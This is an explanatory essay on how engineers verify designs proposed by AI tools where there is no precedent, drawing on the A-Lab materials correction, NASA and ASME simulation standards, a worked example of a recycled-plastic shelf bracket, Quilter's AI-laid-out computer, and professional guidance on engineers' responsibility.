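Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gave an autonomous laboratory a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Machine-learning models proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed the ingredients, heated them and ground the product into powder. To identify the product, the laboratory directed X-rays at the powder, which scatters them in a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged.

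Chemists normally identify a product by comparing its X-ray diffraction pattern with one measured from a known sample. No measured pattern exists for a compound that nobody has made before, so the A-Lab computed patterns for its targets from their predicted structures. One program estimated which compounds were present and in what proportions, and another adjusted the computed pattern to check how well it fitted the measurements.

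The original article reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%. According to Chemistry World, Leeman and colleagues concluded in a 2024 critique that the laboratory had discovered no new materials.

In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, the original team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) say that "new" was meant to describe materials new to the laboratory's prediction software, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They re-analysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive because other known compounds could explain the same patterns. The journal's reviewers assessed this new analysis.

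The corrected success rate is 36 of 57, or 63%. By this account, at least 90% of the successes reported by the automated check were correct, so the correction changed the claim of novelty more than the claim of success. A confirmed success means only that the measured pattern cannot be explained satisfactorily without the target compound, and many of the samples also contained substantial by-products.

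*Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* (2026), a review published nine days before the correction, still gives the original figures of 41 "novel compounds" and a 71% success rate. An AI system that learned from such reviews could treat the disputed compounds as reference data.

The corrected article also shows that a failed trial doesn't always mean the design is bad. Of the 17 targets that the laboratory did not make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. The researchers made two of the missing compounds by grinding the powders again by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, so the fault was in the procedure rather than the predicted material. For three other targets, though, the stability calculation was probably wrong.

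Robot trials have a similar problem when a program judges them. In RoboBuilder, people decided from the videos whether each robot had crossed. Li and colleagues cite a test in which 13 AI models judged from images whether a robot had completed its task. The best model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 77%.

Such a judge is least useful when few designs work. Suppose it correctly identifies 77% of working designs and 77% of failures, and only 10 of 100 designs work. It will accept about eight of the working designs and 21 of the 90 failures, so almost three quarters of the designs it accepts will fail.

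### What a physical trial cannot show

A few successful trials provide little evidence about rare failures. If a machine works in n independent trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n, provided n is fairly large. Showing that a machine fails less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure. RoboBuilder's much more lenient rule required only one crossing in three tries, so a robot that crosses half the time would pass 87.5% of the time.

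Testing one copy of a design doesn't show how much copies differ. Nehme and colleagues built each robot once, so they could not tell whether a failed robot had a bad design or a badly fitted gear. Building it again would sometimes answer that question, and would take about 80 minutes for a typical robot.

Short trials don't show how a design ages. The robots ran for seconds at a time, and each rocket flew once. The recycled-plastic shelf bracket could pass a load test when new and still sag too far years later. Running a trial for as long as the design will operate helps, but this is possible only when that time is short, not for a bridge that has to last a century. In October 2026, NASA fired an RS-25 rocket engine for 500 seconds, as long as these engines burn during a launch.

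A trial also covers only the conditions in which it takes place. The four rockets flew on a clear day in moderate wind, so the results don't show whether they would fly straight in a storm. Engineers can use a simulator to extend the results to other conditions, but then they are relying on its equations again. If a new effect appears in strong wind, as it did at Tacoma Narrows, it may not show up in either the trial or the simulation.

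Trials usually leave out designs that a simulator has rejected. For the single obstacles, Nehme and colleagues built only robots that had passed in simulation, reasonably assuming that most of the others would fail. Their 34% gap therefore measures how often the simulator accepts robots that fail, but not how often it rejects ones that would work.

One part of the study gives limited evidence of such errors. Each of the four agents also designed a single robot for all ten obstacles, and the researchers ran these robots on every course, including those the robots had failed in simulation. Two of the robots each crossed six real courses but had passed only five in simulation. One of these two crossed a real gap that it had failed in simulation only when its start was delayed by 50 milliseconds.

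A simulator can have a small gap because it rejects almost everything. Suppose 50 of 100 designs would work if built. One simulator passes 60 designs, of which 40 work, so its gap, the share of passed designs that fail, is 33%. A stricter one passes ten, of which nine work. Its gap is only 10%, but it rejects 41 working designs. In an unfamiliar field, these may include the most original ones, much as a patched simulator could have hidden Krenn's optical experiment. An engineer can estimate this loss by also building a small random sample of the rejected designs.

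## Engineering practice: approving a design without precedent

Bridges, aircraft and spacecraft have often included materials or shapes that nobody had used before. To approve such designs, engineers test in stages, add a margin for what they don't know, ask independent reviewers to check the work and limit how people may use the result. These methods work the same way whether a person or an AI system drew the design.

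### From material sample to full system

An aircraft maker that wants to build a wing from a new composite starts with small samples. It pulls, crushes, soaks and heats them to measure their strength and how much it varies. It then tests details such as bolted joints, larger pieces such as a section of wing, and finally a complete wing. Each stage has fewer test pieces than the one before, and each piece costs more.

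Testing materials and joints before larger structures makes failures easier to explain. If a wing made of an unfamiliar material broke, the cause could be the material, a joint, a manufacturing error or a wrong load calculation. Engineers who have already tested the material and the joints can rule out most of these. They still need the larger tests, because a thin panel can buckle at a stress that would not damage a small sample.

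Safety factors cover some of the remaining uncertainty. Aviation rules require a wing to hold 1.5 times the largest load expected in service. An A380 wing that Airbus tested in 2006 broke at about 1.45 times that load, and Airbus reinforced the design. Even an experienced manufacturer's strength calculation can therefore be wrong by a few per cent.

Aircraft makers use a fairly low factor of safety because extra weight is expensive, and they can do so because they test and inspect thoroughly. Engineers usually choose a higher factor for an unfamiliar design until tests justify a lower one. But the factor protects only against failures that somebody has calculated.

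An independent reviewer who repeats the calculation with separate software and assumptions can find errors that the designer missed. A second copy of the same language model would not be independent in this way.

### NASA's standard for simulations

NASA developed its standard for models and simulations after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During the shuttle's last flight, engineers used a program to estimate the damage from a piece of insulating foam, but the program's test data covered only much smaller pieces.

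Under the current version of the standard, engineers rate the consequence of a wrong decision and the simulation's influence on that decision. Influence is highest when the simulation is the only evidence. The table shows when NASA expects a project to follow the whole standard. "Optional" means managers decide with NASA's technical authority whether to follow it, and "no" means there is no pressing need to.

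| Main evidence besides the simulation | Minor injury | Severe injury | Death or permanent disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ample tests of similar systems, or a second credible simulation | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Ample tests of similar systems, plus limited tests of the real one or a second credible simulation | Optional | Optional | Yes |
| Some tests of the real system | No | Optional | Optional |
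| Ample tests of the real system | No | No | Optional |

A design without precedent starts in the top row of the table. Testing the real object moves the design down, because approval then depends less on the simulation.

Engineers also give the simulation a level from 0 to 4 on each of eleven factors, including validation, the quality of the input data and independent review. For validation, level 1 means the concept is sound, level 2 means some important results match measurements from a similar system, and level 3 means all important results match measurements from the real system in a representative environment. Level 4 requires matches across the real system's full operating range. Before anyone builds an unprecedented design, its simulation can therefore reach level 2 at most, and only if a similar system exists. NASA advises against combining the levels, so a thorough review cannot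 make up for missing measurements.

NASA sets no minimum levels, so each project chooses its own thresholds and must report any shortfall. Engineers may use a simulation outside its validated range, but they must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how that is likely to affect the results. If they have no estimate of the uncertainty, they must say so. The warning makes it harder for a manager to mistake an extrapolation for a tested result, though it doesn't replace the missing measurements.

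In a handbook on applying the standard, NASA (2026) extends these assessments to AI models that predict how a real system will behave. A surrogate inherits the assumptions of the simulation it was trained on and adds its own limitations. Engineers should also examine the training data, for example to see whether they include abnormal conditions. This may be impossible with a commercial model, and even developers who release a model's parameters often keep its training data private. The handbook treats chatbots that don't predict a system's behaviour as largely outside the standard's scope. If a language model only proposes a bracket design, the engineer would therefore assess the solver that computes the bracket's strength.

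### ASME's standards and a criticism of both approaches

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes separate standards for different fields, including V&V 10 for solid mechanics, V&V 20 for fluid flow and heat transfer, and V&V 40 for medical devices. Under V&V 20, an engineer compares a simulation with a test by subtracting the measured value from the computed one. The engineer then estimates the uncertainty of that difference as √(a² + b² + c²), where a is the numerical uncertainty, b is the uncertainty due to the inputs and c is the measurement uncertainty. If the difference is much larger than this uncertainty, the error probably comes from the equations themselves.

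V&V 40 adapts several ideas from NASA's standard. NAFEMS's *I have not failed. I've just found 10,000 ways that won't work* explains that engineers use V&V 40 to set goals for one specific use and level of risk, and that their own organisation is responsible for judging that risk. In a worked example from ASME (2026), a simulation identifies the size of tibial tray (a component of artificial knees) most likely to fail, so that a laboratory can test that size for fatigue. The approval doesn't depend on the simulation alone, but the simulation still needs checking because an error could lead the laboratory to test the wrong size.

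Szabó, who works for the simulation software company ESRD, objects that complying with the NASA and ASME standards shows only that engineers carried out suitable checks, not that the predictions are reliable enough for the decision. This is a fair criticism of NASA's standard, since a project can comply while reporting a low level of validation. But no general standard could set one acceptable error for both a shelf and a spacecraft, so someone on each project has to choose it, preferably before seeing the results.

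### A printed bracket, from proposal to verdict

Suppose an AI system proposes a shelf bracket for a workshop to print from the new blend of recycled plastic. The bracket must hold 5 kg, or about 50 N, for ten years in a heated room and sag no more than 2.5 mm. Its arm is 125 mm long, 25 mm wide and 12 mm thick, and its back plate is stiff. The supplier lists a stiffness of 2,000 MPa, but nobody has measured the strength of printed parts or loaded the blend for more than a week. The test results in this example are hypothetical.

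The engineer starts with the consequences of failure. A falling shelf could cause a minor injury, and the only evidence so far is a calculation. This puts the bracket in the top row of NASA's table.

The next checks need no new measurements. The bending moment at the corner is 50 × 125/2 = 3,125 N·mm and the section modulus is 600 mm³, so the stress is 5.2 MPa. The supplier's stiffness value gives a sag of 1.7 mm when the arm is first loaded. Neither figure rules out the design.

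The workshop then prints ten bars and pulls them apart across the printed layers, usually the weakest direction. They break at 24 MPa on average, with a standard deviation of 2 MPa. Designing for the average would be unsafe because about half the parts would be weaker. If strengths follow a normal distribution, standard tables for ten samples give a multiplier of 3.98. The engineer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of such bars will be stronger than 24 − 3.98 × 2 = 16 MPa, which is 3.1 times the stress in the bracket. With only five bars, the multiplier would be 5.74 and the usable strength 12.5 MPa, so testing more bars can justify a higher design strength for the same plastic.

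Other bars carry a steady load for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. Their stretch grows by 6% to 9% with each tenfold increase in loading time. The bars loaded to twice the bracket's stress do not break.

Next, the workshop prints three complete brackets. An hour after loading, they sag by 1.75 mm on average, compared with the computed 1.70 mm. The uncertainties are 0.01 mm for the numerical solution, 0.08 mm for the stiffness and 0.05 mm for the measurement, which combine to about 0.1 mm. The 0.05 mm difference is within this uncertainty, so the test gives no evidence that the equation is wrong, although it could easily miss an error of less than 0.1 mm.

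Finally, the engineer mounts a shelf on two brackets on a plasterboard wall and loads it with 30 kg, three times the intended weight, for a day, and it holds. This tests the screws and the wall, for which the solver had no data.

Ten years is 87,600 hours, or almost five tenfold increases from the first hour. If the sag keeps growing at the measured rate, it will reach between 2.3 and 2.7 mm. The 2.5 mm limit falls within that range, and the test covered only about 1% of the required life, so the verdict on the original brief is "test further".

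The engineer can still approve a more limited use. A common rule of thumb allows engineers to extrapolate this kind of test to about ten times its duration, so six weeks of data support a prediction for about a year. With a 3 kg load, the sag after a year would be at most 1.5 mm. The engineer approves the bracket for indoor use with a 3 kg load for one year, and keeps the test samples under load in order to extend the approval if the results stay within the expected range.

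A customer's request for the same bracket to hold 20 kg is rejected because the stress would be 20.8 MPa, above the usable strength of 16 MPa. Making the arm 14 mm thick would reduce the ten-year sag under the original load to at most 1.7 mm. This adds margin, but the long-term data still cover only six weeks.

### A computer that booted on the first attempt

Companies already sell AI design tools for ordinary products. In 2025, the company Quilter used its software to lay out a small computer, placing the components on circuit boards and connecting them with copper tracks. VentureBeat reports that the computer had two boards with 843 components and 5,141 pins, and started the Linux operating system on its first attempt.

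People had made many of the design decisions beforehand. Quilter's *Preparing an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) explains that the company kept the circuit diagram published by the chip manufacturer NXP for this kind of computer, so any failure would be due to the layout. Engineers also set the outline of the boards, fixed the positions of the connectors, marked the connections that needed special care and assigned groups of components to regions. The software arranged the components within those regions and routed the tracks. The field is well documented, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would perform in a domain where data are missing.

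Quilter's *Cleaning Up an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that the layout broke none of its design rules, but engineers still had to correct several tracks by hand. The software had adjusted track lengths so that related signals would arrive together, but it had left out the delay in vias, the plated holes that carry signals between layers. When the engineers included this delay, those tracks missed their timing targets. The rule check had passed a layout that didn't account for a physical effect, much as the optics program passed floating solar panels.

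Quilter does not report building the uncorrected layout, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The company has published the files from before and after the corrections, which would help an outside laboratory find out. The laboratory would have to finish the wiring first, because the software routed only about 98% of it.

According to Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025), engineers first tested the larger board with an NXP processor module known to work, then with their own module. The memory ran at full speed, and the computer remained stable while handling a camera, a display and a network connection at once. Several copies behaved alike. Quilter had not yet tested radio interference, long-term reliability, behaviour over a wide range of temperatures or variation across a larger batch.

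Quilter says that only about 10% of first board versions work, but that figure presumably includes boards with new circuit diagrams, whereas NXP's diagram had already worked. A fairer comparison for Quilter's success would be the first-time success rate of human specialists working from the same diagram.

Quilter also reports that its engineers spent 38.5 hours on the layout, compared with quotes of 428 hours for doing it by hand. The 38.5 hours cover only corrections, 12 for one board and 26.5 for the other, so they exclude preparing the design and testing the finished computer. The 428 hours were quoted rather than measured, so a specialist might have taken more or less time.

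The larger problem is that published successes show AI-assisted design can work, but not how often it does. Quilter's chief executive told VentureBeat that the software doesn't yet help enough with some boards to justify the clean-up, but the company doesn't say how many boards were attempted, abandoned or built unsuccessfully. Reports on LEAP 71's rocket engines don't give equivalent figures either. Companies have much more reason to publicise working products than failed ones.

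### Faster design and the wait for tests

If software shortens the layout but not the testing, testing takes up a larger share of the work. Suppose, for illustration, that a board needs 200 hours of testing. With Quilter's numbers, layout and testing together would fall from 628 hours to 238.5. The layout would be 11 times faster, but the whole job only 2.6 times faster, and testing would grow from 32% of the work to 84%.

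The effect is stronger where a test cannot be sped up. For example, an AI system could draw a hundred brackets in an afternoon, but a 1,000-hour load test still takes six weeks.

However, designs can share some of the testing. Once a laboratory has measured the recycled plastic, engineers can use the results for every bracket printed the same way from it. Faster design can also speed up testing. VentureBeat reports that Quilter has concentrated on boards for test equipment and evaluation, which often wait behind more urgent products. A shift towards verification is therefore likely, but these cases don't show how large it is, because Quilter doesn't report its testing hours.

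Pressure to keep up could also lead engineers to check each design less carefully. Shorter design time would then be a poor measure of progress, because some of the time saved may come from skipped checks.

### Who answers for the design

Professional bodies agree that the engineer remains responsible. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) and ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a report for American engineering firms, both take this position. In Canada, APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) states that Alberta engineers' existing duties still apply when they use AI. Ontario's regulator has adopted similar advice from British Columbia.

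The most detailed of these documents is the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador. Engineers there must independently verify AI-generated designs and keep records of how they did so. They cannot blame the software in the regulator's disciplinary proceedings. Only the courts can decide who is legally liable for damage.

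*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics case from the US National Society of Professional Engineers, describes an engineer who used an unfamiliar AI tool to draft plans for groundwater infrastructure and gave them only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The society's ethics board judged that using the tool was acceptable but that the engineer had failed to remain in "responsible charge" of the work. By the society's definition, reviewing finished drawings without taking part in the design does not meet this standard. An engineer who uses AI should therefore set the constraints at the start and question the proposals along the way.

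Guidance differs on whether engineers must disclose their use of AI. The ethics board found no general duty to tell the client about the AI tool unless the contract requires it, but it recommended considering disclosure when AI plays a significant role. PEGNL requires disclosure whenever AI materially influences the work.

PEGNL also tells engineers to test an AI tool on problems with known answers in the relevant field. A missing domain may have no such problems. That leaves independent verification by "traditional methods or professional judgment", but judgement is also weaker in a field where nobody has experience. An engineer asked to approve the recycled-plastic bracket would need the sample and part tests first, and could reasonably refuse to sign without them.
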